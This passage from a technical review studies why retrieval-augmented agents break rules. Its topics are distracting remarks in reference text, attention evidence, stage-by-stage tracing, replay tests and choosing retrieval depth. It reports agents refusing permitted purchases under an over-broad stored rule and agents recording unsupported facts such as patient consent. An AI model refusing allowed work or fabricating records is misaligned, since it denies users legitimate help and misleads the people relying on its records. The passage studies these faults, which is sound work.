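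Reference material often contains remarks that resemble instructions but are not meant for the model, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph. If mistaking these remarks for commands is one cause of distraction, the model's output should show their effects, and models trained to be more responsive to instructions might make the mistake more often.

In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called DistractionIF. Each item pairs one task, such as translating a text or extracting names from it, with a reference text that contains three harmless remarks of this kind. In one item, the model has to extract the people, places, times and events from an incident report. The comments below the report include requests for colleagues to wrap text at 15 characters, follow a Python style guide and use numbered lists in a weekly summary. A model that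 returns the names as a numbered list has followed a remark intended for someone else.

An answer passes only if it completes the task, keeps the right format and ignores all three remarks. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgements for each of several representative models. The researchers placed the task in the same message as the text, in a later message or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions.

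Without reasoning, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters passed 65.97% of items averaged over the three arrangements, compared with 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model. Passing required completing the task, so the small model did not pass by doing nothing, but it may have ignored the remarks because it is worse at following instructions in general. A useful control would present the same remarks as real instructions from the user and measure how often each model follows them.

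Reasoning worsened the performance of dense Qwen3 models, which use all their parameters for every token, at sizes up to about 32 billion parameters. It improved all three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Su, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this design from that of size, because no dense model was as large as the biggest mixture-of-experts models.

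#### The perplexity margin

To explain why larger models did worse, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to a correct answer and to a distracted one. They used perplexity, which for an answer of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A lower perplexity means the model assigns the answer's tokens higher probabilities on average.

The robustness margin is the perplexity of the distracted answer divided by that of the correct one. Suppose both answers are two tokens long, and a small model gives each token of the correct answer a probability of 0.5. That answer's perplexity is (0.5 × 0.5)^(−1/2), or 2. If the model gives the tokens of the distracted answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, that answer's perplexity is 4, and the margin is 4/2, or 2. Now suppose a larger model gives both correct tokens a probability of 0.8 and both distracted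 ones 0.5. The perplexities are 1.25 and 2, and the margin is 1.6. The larger model gives the correct answer a higher probability, but its margin is smaller because the perplexity of the distracted answer fell by a larger proportion.

The Qwen3 models showed this pattern.

| Model | Perplexity of correct answers | Perplexity of distracted answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
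| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

Su, Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models lose the ability to tell distracted answers from correct ones. However, Qwen3-235B wrote all the distracted answers, while Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct ones. The larger Qwen3 models may write more like Qwen3-235B and so assign its answers higher probability regardless of their content. Testing distracted answers from a different family of models would help rule this out.

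The margin also does not determine how often a model is distracted. If the margin is 1.30 and both answers are 100 tokens long, the correct answer would be over a hundred billion times as likely as the distracted one, because the difference compounds with every token (1.30¹⁰⁰). But this compares only two specific answers, and the model can be distracted in many other ways.

A training experiment in the same study weakens the explanation further. Training Qwen3-8B to ignore the remarks raised its average score from 59.1% to 69.3%, but its margin rose only from 1.45 to 1.51. The trained model did better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model despite having a far smaller margin.

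#### What this means for retrieved rules

In DistractionIF, the model should ignore a passing remark in its reference material, whereas in Marcus's case it should act on one. A model that readily treats remarks as instructions would therefore do badly on DistractionIF and possibly well in Marcus's case. The planted-rule results are consistent with this, since Llama-3.3-70B applied more of the BRIDGE-retrieved rules than Qwen2.5-7B did, although the two models differ in much more than size.

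A model trained to treat all reference text as passive data may therefore follow the user's request more reliably but ignore rules that reach it through memory. This training did not reduce Qwen3-8B's scores on two general tests of instruction following, but those tests put the instructions in the request, not in retrieved text.

### Attention

A language model's attention heads determine how information from earlier tokens contributes to the next one. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies each token's vector by its weight and adds up the results. If weight goes to a distractor instead of the gold item, the gold item may have less influence on the output.

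Zhao and colleagues measured this in four models that take both images and text. They asked the models questions about images, with and without retrieved text that was highly relevant or contained the answer. Retrieval improved average accuracy, but the models also got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly from the image alone. With the text present, the share of attention on the image fell by 12.1% to 41.1%.

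Some of that drop is inevitable because the attention weights must add up to 1. If a context has 600 image tokens and 100 other tokens, all with equal weight, the image receives 600/700 of the attention, or 86%. Adding 300 text tokens reduces its share to 600/1,000, or 60%, a relative drop of 30%, even though no token has become more or less relevant. The measured drop alone therefore doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

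The researchers also found that the remaining attention moved within the image, from the part the question was about to the background. The fixed total cannot explain this shift. They illustrate the shift with heat maps, after removing tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever the question is.

To test whether attention causes the errors, the researchers changed it. Their method places one copy of the question directly after the image and another after the retrieved text, then replaces half of the second copy's attention with the first copy's attention to the image. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this corrected 74.7% of the answers that retrieval had made wrong on one dataset and 44.4% on another. The effect on the whole dataset is a fairer measure, because the researchers selected only questions the model got wrong with retrieval, where any change to the model could only improve the results.

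| Set-up | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question before the retrieved text | 65.46% | 63.80% |
| Question after the retrieved text | 68.17% | 61.92% |
| Question in both places | 69.65% | 63.85% |
| Question in both places, with changed attention | 70.22% | 64.91% |

Repeating the question accounted for 4.2 of LLaVA's 4.8-point gain, and changing the attention added only 0.6. For Qwen, repeating the question made almost no difference, and changing the attention added 1.1. These results suggest that attention has some causal effect on accuracy, but a smaller one than the measured shift in attention might imply. Repeating the question may also redirect attention, so the table does not show how much of LLaVA's 4.2-point gain from repetition came from attention.

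Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant statement added, such as one about the weight of a cat and a dog, and measured the model's attention to that statement. Attention to it was much higher when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

This fits the idea that attention to distractors causes errors, but the errors could also cause the attention. Once a model has started to use the cat's weight in a calculation, it has to attend to that number to copy it. High attention may also mean that the model is checking a statement before rejecting it. And a large attention weight does not guarantee a large influence, because the contribution also depends on the vector that the weight multiplies.

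Attention measurements can show where a model drew information from and help a researcher decide what to test. To prove that a distractor caused an error, the researcher has to remove the distractor or block attention to it and see whether the output changes. Most developers can only remove the distractor, because they can't access the attention weights of commercial models.

### Whether larger and newer models suffer less

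DistractionIF suggests that larger models are easier to distract, but Lee and colleagues found the opposite in the same model family, Qwen3. They tested six models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on NoisyBench, and the larger ones generally lost less accuracy to distractors. The biggest improvement was between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the models with 14 and 32 billion performed almost identically.

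The results most likely conflict because the benchmarks use different types of distractor. NoisyBench mostly adds irrelevant information, and larger models are better at judging relevance. DistractionIF adds requests, which larger models are better at noticing and carrying out. If this is right, a larger model should make fewer mistakes when the competing material is information but may make more when it contains requests.

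Other tests of information give mixed results on whether larger models resist distraction better. Amiraz and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama lost almost as much performance as an 8-billion one, while Poikarayil and colleagues' newer and larger Qwen model resisted outdated statements far better than the older, smaller one. In Levy and colleagues' tests, additional documents lowered the score of the smaller version of each model less, but some of the smaller versions had low scores to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.19 out of 1 when it received just the necessary paragraphs, compared with 0.44 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

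Models that perform well without distractors are not necessarily robust to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average score on NoisyBench without distractors, but hard distractors lowered it by 29%. The drop for gpt-oss-120b was 21%, which left it with a higher score than Gemini.

Newer models may have improved, but these experiments can't show by how much, because the most recent models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. On DistractionIF, the leading commercial models generally did better than the open ones, but none ignored the remarks consistently. Zhu and colleagues tested newer models on similar skills and found that Claude Opus 4.7 handled several times as many distractors as GPT-5.5 before its choices got noticeably worse, so even models of about the same age can differ widely.

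## Finding which stage caused a violation

Competing material can displace a rule only if the rule reached the reader. In many violations the rule never did, because of a fault in the store or the search. A developer should therefore check how far the broken rule got through the system before changing anything.

### Checking the stages in order

Four checks follow the rule from the store to the output:

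1. Did the store contain the rule? Look at the store as it was when the request arrived, and make sure the entry includes the rule's conditions and exceptions.
2. Did the search return the rule? Look for it in the results for that request.
3. Was the rule in the final context? Look at the exact input the model received for the response that broke the rule.
4. Did the reader apply the rule? If the first three answers are yes and the output still broke the rule, the case is "retrieved but not applied", and a replay can help to find the cause.

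The first failed check shows where to start, but a later stage may also have a fault. For example, the reader model may still ignore a rule after the developer fixes the search that missed it. The checks need logs of the store, the search results and the full text of every model call, so a developer who keeps only the outputs can't run them later.

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) automated a similar sequence for four memory systems, including Mem0. The benchmark stores short texts and asks questions about them, and GPT-5 mini grades each memory needed to answer a question. The grader receives the question, the correct answer, the whole store and everything the search returned. It checks whether the store contains any trace of the memory, whether the important details survived, whether the search returned the memory, and whether the answer used it. The first failed check determines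 whether the failure is labelled a storage, summary, retrieval or reasoning error.

In one text, a man called Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. When the memory system summarized the text, it kept the automatons and a motivation chart but dropped the threshold. Asked whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10, the model replied that he probably wouldn't start a full build but might do something smaller. The error occurred in the summary, so no change to the search or the prompt could have recovered the missing number.

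The systems failed at different stages. Mem0 often failed to store all the details of the longest texts, while the others usually stored something but lost details or failed to retrieve it. A baseline that stored every text word for word could not make storage or summary errors. It did worst on questions that needed several scattered facts, because the search tended to miss some of them.

Reasoning errors, the closest equivalent of "retrieved but not applied", were rare. On most tasks they did not clearly increase when the search returned twenty items instead of five. The exception was a set of questions about people the model had no information on, where the correct reply was to say so. Retrieving more items brought in more profiles of other people, and the model sometimes said it didn't remember the person and then answered from someone else's habits. Reasoning errors may be more common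 in ordinary work, because many MemFail questions are directly about a stored fact, while a request like Marcus's never mentions the rule.

It is also unclear how accurately the grader identifies reasoning errors. Garg and colleagues graded 364 memories by hand, and the grader's label matched theirs for 98.4%. But none of the 364 was a reasoning error, and their published examples of this label are doubtful. In one, a terrier called Nacho barks at passersby only from an upstairs balcony. In the retrieved memory, he "usually" starts from there, and the model predicts that he will probably go up and bark even though he is downstairs. The label attributes the error to the model's reasoning, but the memory had already lost the word "only". In the other two examples, the memory is also weaker than the original statement.

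A developer should therefore compare the wording that reached the reader with the original rule, not just check that the context contains something on the same subject.

MemFail's test program puts everything the search returns into the prompt, so MemFail has no separate check for the final context. Many other systems need that check because they shorten, merge or drop results after the search.

### Rules that never reached the reader

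Some rules apply to every request of a certain kind, whatever its subject. A search that ranks text by its resemblance to the request can easily miss them.

Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*. They work at SAP Signavio, a business process software company, and tested an agent that enters purchase requests for employees. They wrote nine documents containing 11 purchasing rules for an invented company, and ten requests that the agent should either carry out or refuse. With RAG, the agent received the five passages closest to the request, each about 600 characters long.

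One employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost centre, the budget to charge. The company requires a cost centre for every purchase, but this rule was in a finance policy that did not resemble a request for notebooks. The search missed the policy, and the agent entered the purchase. Making retrieved rules more prominent in the prompt would not have helped, because this rule was never retrieved.

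Without documents, the agent did the right thing in 30% of runs. With RAG, it did so in 70% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 80% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers' own system, which stores each rule separately with a description of when it applies, reached 88% and 95%, respectively. Most of its remaining errors were refusals of permitted purchases. Kirchdorfer and colleagues traced these to a rule the system had stored with too broad a scope, which is a fault at the first stage. The percentages are rough, since each comes from four runs of the same ten requests.

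An agent can also have a rule available and never open it. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 administrative healthcare tasks and a handbook of 1,290 documents. The tasks involved asking an insurer to approve a treatment, reviewing such a request for the insurer, or enrolling patients in care programmes. Across 30 combinations of model and agent software, each run three times on every task, agents opened or searched an average of 29.3% of the policies behind the correct solution.

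The share was 18.5% for policy-compliance failures, in which the agent misread the text of a rule. It was 66.4% for hallucination failures, in which the agent recorded something that its sources contradicted or did not support, such as a patient's consent. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents had skipped the policy in the first type of failure, and had read it but contradicted it in the second.

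The type of task explains much of this contrast. Failed runs opened 62.9% of the relevant policies in care management, 21.0% in insurers' reviews and 1.5% in requests for approval. The last figure is low partly because the answer key for those tasks cites codes for steps in a decision tree, which rarely appear in an agent's searches. The table shows what each type of failure would have scored if every failed run had opened the average share for its type of task.

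| Type of failure | Failed runs | Policies opened | Expected from the mix of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 778 | 18.5% | 18.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2,083 | 44.0% | 37.8% |
| Hallucination | 48 | 66.4% | 50.1% |

Agents with policy-compliance failures had therefore read about as much as other agents that failed at the same kinds of task. Hallucination failures remain above the expected figure, but there were only 48.

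The study has better evidence that reading the handbook matters. In care management, successful runs opened 82.3% of the relevant policies, compared with 62.9% for failed ones. Removing the part of the handbook that describes each role's workflow lowered GPT-5.5's success rate on insurers' reviews from 32.0% to 17.3%.

An agent that opened a rule early in a long session may also no longer have it in context when it makes the decision. In one test, Chen and colleagues gave agents 25 tasks in a single session. On the approval requests, GPT-5.5 filled its context window and had to condense its history four to six times per session, and its success rate fell from 29.3% to 8.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 never had to condense its history, yet its rate fell from 24.0% to 8.0%, so lost text cannot fully explain the drops. The third check should still use the input for the call that broke the rule, not the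 input at the start of the session.

Some apparent violations come from the test. Under the χ-Bench handbook, a patient's clear refusal to join a care programme is final. But in 15 of the 25 care-management tasks, the patient refuses at first, and a run passes only if the patient later agrees to enrol. An agent that obeyed the handbook and closed the case would fail. A developer should confirm that the output broke the rule before tracing the violation.

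### How much each stage contributes

After tracing a large sample of requests, a developer can estimate how much a repair at each stage would help:

violation rate = r × e1 + (1 − r) × e0

Here r is recall, the share of requests for which the rule was retrieved and reached the context. The violation rate is e1 when the rule was in the context and e0 when it was not. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives this formula for a different kind of recall, a model's ability to recall facts already in its context. The formula only weights the two violation rates by how often each case occurs, so it applies equally well to recall by a search system.

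Suppose the rule reaches the reader in 80% of requests. The reader breaks it in 30% of those cases, and in 90% of the cases where the rule is missing. The violation rate is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.24 + 0.18, or 42%. The table compares three changes to this invented system.

| System | r | e1 | e0 | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 42% |
| Perfect recall | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 30% |
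| Half as many violations when the rule is present | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 30% |
| Deeper search that adds distractors | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 42.5% |

Perfect recall and halving e1 reduce violations equally, so the developer can choose whichever is easier. The deeper search raises r to 0.95 by finding three-quarters of the rules the original search missed, but the extra material makes the reader ignore more of the rules it receives, and the violation rate doesn't improve. A rise in e1 from 0.30 to about 0.395 is enough to cancel the benefit.

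In Liu and colleagues' audit of BRIDGE, r was 1, so every violation counted toward e1 and better search could not have prevented any of them (see "Testing whether a retrieved rule governs new work").

The formula describes the violations that occurred but does not predict the effect of a repair. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that a change to retrieval can also change e1 and e0, as the deeper search does here. The requests for which a search finds the rule may also be easier than the others, because a rule that closely matches the request is easier to find and the reader may be more likely to recognise that it applies. If so, the rules that a better search adds would have a higher violation rate than the current e1, and perfect recall would leave more than 30% of requests in violation.

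When a request depends on several rules, r has to be the chance that all of them reach the context, which can be much lower than each rule's recall. Ravulapalli and Chadha give bounds that hold even if the misses are related. This chance is at most the lowest individual recall and at least 1 minus the sum of the individual miss rates. With five rules at 95% recall each, it lies between 75% and 95%.

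### What counts as retrieving the rule

The value of r also depends on what counts as finding the rule. Exact recall counts only the item that the test's designers marked as correct. But another item may state the same rule, or contain enough information for the right decision, so exact recall can make a search look less useful than it is.

Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, tested this with a simulated airline service desk from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to decide whether an agent's next action should go ahead, wait for more evidence or be blocked, always giving it the statement that governed the decision. In the test, they changed only that statement and scored 85 decisions with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible decisions.

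| Statement supplied | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The correct rule | 0.604 |
| The search's first result | 0.580 |
| A random wrong statement | 0.315 |
| None | 0.206 |

The search ranked the correct rule first, among 122 candidates, for only 7% of the decisions. The model still did nearly as well with the search's first result as with the correct rule, so low exact recall may not mean that the search was useless. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.23 worse to 0.21 better, so the search could still have lowered the score substantially. For one model with more intensive training, the search's results lowered the score by 0.15.

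Equivalent rules explain only a small part of this result. In 79 decisions, the first retrieved statement was not the correct rule. One annotator judged it sufficient in 10 of them, partly relevant in 10 and inapplicable in 59. The inapplicable statements may have helped because they described similar situations. They were also about twice as long as the random ones, and Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein could not rule out that length contributed.

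A statement that is only related to the rule is less likely to help with work like Marcus's. A model choosing among three decisions can pick the right one for the wrong reason, but it can't apply a specific approval limit that isn't in its context. A developer should therefore count a rule as retrieved only if at least one item in the context states it in full.

### Replaying a request

The formula puts every violation that occurred with the rule in context into e1, but it does not separate distraction from other causes. To do that, the developer can send the same request again with different contexts:

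1. The rule alone.
2. The rule with unrelated text as long as the items the search retrieved.
3. The rule with the items the search actually retrieved.
4. The same items, with the rule made prominent among them.

The model, settings, standing instructions and request must stay the same. In the first three contexts, the rule should keep the wording that originally reached the reader, even if that was half a sentence in a note. Replacing it with a clear instruction would change its prominence as well as its surroundings. The second and third contexts should also have the same number of items, with the rule in the same position. For the fourth, the developer can keep the wording but move the rule to the top under a label. Any retrieved item the task needs, such as a file to edit, belongs in all four contexts.

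The second context is necessary because unrelated text can do harm by itself, as it did in the question-answering tests. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave small models a single fact and then a question about it, with or without 256 tokens of filler in between. With the filler, Pythia-410M lost more than half of its accuracy, but Qwen2.5-1.5B lost less than 2%.

The table gives invented violation rates for five patterns and the most likely explanation of each. The explanations correspond to the causes in "Why models reason from the competing material".

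| Rule alone | With unrelated text | With the retrieved items | Rule made prominent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 40% | 15% | The content of the retrieved items displaced the rule |
| 10% | 40% | 40% | 15% | The amount of text made the rule harder to use |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 15% | The rule was too inconspicuous, even by itself |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | The rule is unclear, or the reader gives it low priority |
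| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | The original violation was a rare one, or the replay differs from the original run |

Only the first pattern is good evidence that particular retrieved items caused the violations. The developer can then remove those items one at a time to find out which ones matter, and check whether the output copies anything from them. In the second pattern, shortening the context should help no matter which items are cut. An improvement in the fourth context does not show that distraction was the cause, because a more prominent rule also helps in the third pattern.

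Violations will often have more than one cause. If the violation rates were 10%, 20% and 40% in the first three contexts, the extra text would account for about 10 percentage points and its content for another 20.

Two further runs make the results easier to interpret. The first uses the retrieved items without the rule. If the reader complies just as often, it was not relying on the rule. The second uses a request to which the rule does not apply, because a prominent rule may lead the reader to refuse or restrict allowed work, as when the purchasing agent refused permitted orders. Ravulapalli and Chadha recommend a similar check.

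Each context needs many repeats, since a model can follow a rule in one run and break it in the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two violation rates p1 and p2, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many runs per context:

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

For rates of 30% and 40%, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 runs per context and 1,400 for all four. With only 100 runs per context, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, which is larger than the 10-point difference. Larger effects need far fewer runs, about 90 per context to tell 30% from 50% and about 30 to tell 10% from 40%. A developer with a small budget can look for a large effect first, but a small difference between tests with few runs does not prove that distraction is absent.

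These numbers assume that the runs are independent. Repeating one request 350 times can show what caused violations on that request, but not much about the rest of the system. To learn about the system, the tester should replay many different requests in all four contexts, calculate the differences for each request and average them. For the same number of runs, a hundred requests with four repeats each give a far better estimate for the system than four requests with a hundred repeats each.

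## Choosing what enters the context

If a replay shows that the retrieved items or the amount of text caused violations, the developer can change what the system puts in the context. However, any step that removes distractors can also remove the rule.

### What to search for

A search for text that resembles the request is more likely to return text that helps answer it than rules about how to do the work, such as Marcus's rate limits.

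In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how many obligations a request leaves out by analysing CL-Bench, a benchmark of 1,899 tasks. Each task comes with a long text, such as a product manual or a set of regulations, and a grading checklist. In their example, the request is for a log of anomalies in a stream of events, but the text also requires the log to contain the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" if the stream skips a reserved event number. A model that reports the missing number without the flag fails.

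Of the 31,592 checklist items, 55.4% test whether the answer follows a local rule like this one, 22.6% test the answer's content, and the rest were ambiguous. Although 95.5% of the rule items can be traced to the supplied material, a reader could infer only 23.3% of them from the request alone. For about three-quarters of the rules, then, the request gives a search little information to use. A search could still find some of these rules, because a rule can share words with a request that doesn't imply it. The flag rule, for instance, mentions logs and events.

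Retrieval did not improve results, and Zhong and colleagues infer from this that it drops such rules. GPT-5.1 completed 22.6% of the tasks with the full text and between 19.0% and 23.3% with seven methods that search, rerank or restructure it. But these scores do not measure which rules reached the model. The seven methods' scores are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which fits a sample of 300 tasks better than the full 1,899. If so, each of those scores has a margin of error of nearly five points, and the methods may be no worse than the full text.

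To find more rules, a model could list the kinds that might apply to a public endpoint, probably including rate limiting, and then run a second search for them. This won't work for a rule that nobody could guess, such as one that specifies the exact wording of a flag. Another option is to store each rule with a description of when it applies, as the purchasing system built at SAP Signavio does. The search then compares the request with that description instead of with the conversation in which the rule came up. The description has to be accurate, since one that was too broad made that system refuse permitted purchases.

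When the whole text fits in the context, the model can look for the rules itself. GPT-5.1 completed 26.1% of the CL-Bench tasks, up from 22.6%, when it listed the obligations in the text before answering and kept the list in its context.

### How many items to take

Retrieving more items (a larger k) makes it more likely that the rule is among them, but it also adds text that may displace the rule. In question answering, the benefit usually shrinks as k grows. Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMRAG*, gave Llama-3.1-70B up to 50 web pages per question. Recall kept rising, to about 80%, but the model's score (the share of accurate answers minus the share of hallucinated ones) levelled off after 10 pages.

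Yang, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *RaMem*, found a similar but weaker effect with short memories of long conversations. They compared their memory system, RaMem, with an existing one, SimpleMem. The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B as the reader. F1 here measures how closely an answer's words match those of the reference answer.

| Memories passed to the reader | SimpleMem recall | SimpleMem F1 | RaMem recall | RaMem F1 |
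|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.9% | 33.4 | 51.1% | 34.5 |
| 5 | 51.0% | 35.2 | 58.5% | 37.5 |
| 10 | 59.8% | 38.1 | 67.4% | 40.3 |
| 15 | 63.6% | 39.5 | 70.7% | 41.4 |
| 20 | 66.6% | 39.9 | 73.3% | 41.8 |

Answers kept improving as the number of memories rose to 20. Each extra point of recall added about a third of a point of F1 between 3 and 10 memories, and about a quarter of a point between 10 and 20. But in Poikarayil and colleagues' test, accuracy fell as the token limit rose from 64 to 512, because the context already included the newest statement at the lowest limit.

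The best k for one system is therefore a poor guide to the best k for another. The best k also depends on the size of the items. Ten of RaMem's memories take up about 680 tokens, while BRIDGE's ten chunks take up several thousand.

A developer who cares about rules should choose k by compliance. The invented figures below show how the two measures can disagree.

| k | Rule retrieved | Compliance when retrieved | Compliance when not retrieved | Overall compliance |
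|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 75% | 10% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 72% | 10% | 65.8% |
| 20 | 96% | 64% | 10% | 61.8% |

Recall is highest at k = 20, but compliance is highest at k = 10. To find the best k for compliance in a real system, the developer has to run the same set of requests with known rules at each value of k, using the same reader and prompt. As in a replay, the set should include requests to which no rule applies. The developer should also score task success separately, because a small k can leave out reference material that the task requires.

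Small differences between settings are hard to detect. Telling 62.0% from 65.8% takes about 2,500 runs per setting, by the sample-size formula for replays. Most developers can only rule out values that are clearly too low or too high. If several values perform about equally well, the smallest is usually best because it costs less and adds less text that could distract the model from the rule. Developers should confirm the choice on a second set of requests, since the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

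### Reranking and relevance thresholds

A reranker can move the right item up the list, as it did with the medical calculators in the skill-selection tests, and so allow a smaller k. But distraction remains a risk. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages that a reranker ranks near the top are more distracting than those from an ordinary search.

A rule's rank depends on how the reranker scores passages. One that scores them by how well they answer the request would probably rank Marcus's remark below code for other endpoints. A language model instructed to look for constraints on the work might rank it higher, but a developer would have to test this on real requests.

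A relevance threshold removes every item that scores too low, so the number of items left varies and can be zero, which helps when the store contains nothing useful. But an aside in a conversation about something else often scores low, so a threshold can remove the rule before it removes the distractors. At least three unrelated conversations scored higher than the one with Marcus's rule, and any threshold strict enough to exclude them would also have excluded the rule. A stricter threshold also didn't help in the tests of agents on simulated websites.

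### Matching memories to their original circumstances

Two memories can be about the same people and subject but come from different occasions. If a user asks what Sarah decided after her appointment in late March, a memory of her decision after another appointment is a hard distractor. RaMem tries to separate such memories by time.

RaMem stores each memory with the start and end times of the conversation it came from, along with the people, places and topic involved. A language model looks for a time expression in each question and converts it into a range of dates. RaMem then widens the range by five days on either side, because people often mention an event some days before or after it happens. A memory matches if its conversation overlaps the widened range. Matching memories go to the top of the list, and the other search results follow in their usual order. If the question contains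 no usable time expression, RaMem ranks the memories by content alone.

Yang and colleagues tested this on questions for which SimpleMem's top five results included at least one distractor. They defined a distractor as a memory that shares people, topics or keywords with the question or the correct memory but comes from the wrong time. With Qwen3-8B, a distractor ranked first for 38.5% of these questions, down from 45.9% with SimpleMem. Recall at 10 rose from 60.4% to 68.3%, and F1 from 41.2 to 44.9.

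The higher recall is better evidence than the drop in distractors. RaMem favours memories from the right dates, and the definition of a distractor depends on wrong dates, so some drop was almost guaranteed. The "confusable" questions made up 1,443 of the 1,499 questions in the analysis, so they were most of the set rather than a small, difficult group.

RaMem depends on accurate dates, and it did much worse with wrong dates than with none. For the 212 questions with a usable time expression, recall at 10 was about 72% with the correct dates, 42% when RaMem did not use dates, and 18% when the researchers shuffled the dates among the memories.

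The reader also needed the dates. When the researchers gave it the same memories for those questions without their dates and other details, F1 fell from 52.3 to 42.5, even though recall was unchanged.

This method would probably do little for Marcus. His request mentions no date, so RaMem would rank his conversations by content, as other systems do. If he had asked for "an endpoint like the one from last week", RaMem would have put last week's conversations first and might have pushed the older rule out of the top k. A standing rule applies beyond the circumstances in which it was stated, so a system that matches by time should exempt such rules. Time matching works better for facts and decisions that belong to one occasion.

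### Removing superseded statements

If a newer rule has replaced an older one, the old version should not enter the context. In Poikarayil and colleagues' test with four statements, Qwen2.5-7B made no errors when the outdated statement was missing.

A memory system can also keep both versions of a fact and use dates to tell them apart. On LongMemEval-S questions about changed facts, RaMem answered 83.3% correctly, compared with 79.5% for SimpleMem and 92.3% for LightMem, another memory system. These percentages fit a set of 78 questions, so RaMem's lead over SimpleMem is only three questions. The systems differ in many other ways, so the scores don't show how much of the difference comes from how they handle outdated facts.

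Removal is risky because a newer statement does not always replace an older one. If Marcus says the status page needs no rate limit this week, he is making an exception to the general rule, but a program that keeps only the latest statement on each subject would delete that rule. A safer design marks a rule as retired only when another rule explicitly replaces it, and records who made the change. The search can skip retired rules by default, while the store keeps them for questions about the past.

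### Withholding a memory or a skill

A search returns the closest matches even when none of them helps. Some systems therefore decide after the search whether to add any of the results to the context.

In *Learning When to Remember*, Iscan (2026) designed such a step for coding agents that store past repairs. He had noticed that a locked database and an outdated database structure produced almost the same error messages but needed different repairs. His controller, RSCB-MC, examines 16 features of the search results, including the score of the best match, its lead over the second and how often similar memories have been wrong before. It then chooses among seven actions, which include adding the best match, adding a summary of the top three and adding nothing.

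The controller learns from rewards. It earns 2 points for adding a memory that proves correct, loses 4 for adding a harmful one, and earns 0.5 for correctly withholding one. Ignoring the smaller terms, if the best match is useful with probability p, adding it earns 2p − 4(1 − p) points on average, and withholding it earns 0.5(1 − p). Adding is better only when p is above 4.5/6.5, or about 69%.

That threshold may suit past repairs, because an agent can still work out the problem without seeing one. It is too strict for many rules, because an agent often can't work out a rule it hasn't been given. The reward also has no penalty for withholding something the agent needed. A 10-point penalty for this would lower the threshold to 4.5/16.5, or about 27%.

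In the tests, RSCB-MC's caution kept out both misleading and useful memories. It added none of the memories in 32 cases where the best match looked right but was wrong. In another test of 56 cases, it withheld memory every time, which was a mistake in 42.9% of them. A program that never used memory would have had the same results in both tests. In a replay of 40 events with each of two random seeds, RSCB-MC withheld memory in 35% of cases and succeeded in 62.5%, compared with a 50% success rate for a system that always added the best match. That system added harmful memories in 17.5% of cases, while RSCB-MC added none. Iscan judged success from labels and ran no language model, so these tests do not show how an agent would have used the memories.

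In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the agent to decide for itself whether to open a skill. They first ran agents on the same tasks with and without access to skills. Across 513 pairs of runs, access turned a failure into a success in 13.5% of them and a success into a failure in 8.4%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since agents' results vary between runs. Skills in the harmful cases resembled the task about as closely as those in the helpful cases, so a similarity threshold could not have separated them.

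The training method SelSkill branches an agent's run at a point where the agent might open a skill, continuing once with the skill and once without. The agent learns to prefer the continuation that succeeds, or the shorter one if both succeed. SelSkill also trains the agent on pairs of complete runs, one successful and one not.

| Set-up | Simulated household tasks, Qwen3-8B | Skills opened per task | Function-calling tasks, Qwen3-14B | Skills opened per task |
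|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 78.9% | – | 14.1% | – |
| Skills, before this training | 75.8% | 2.55 | 18.5% | 0.73 |
| Skills, after this training | 86.7% | 0.44 | 24.2% | 1.01 |

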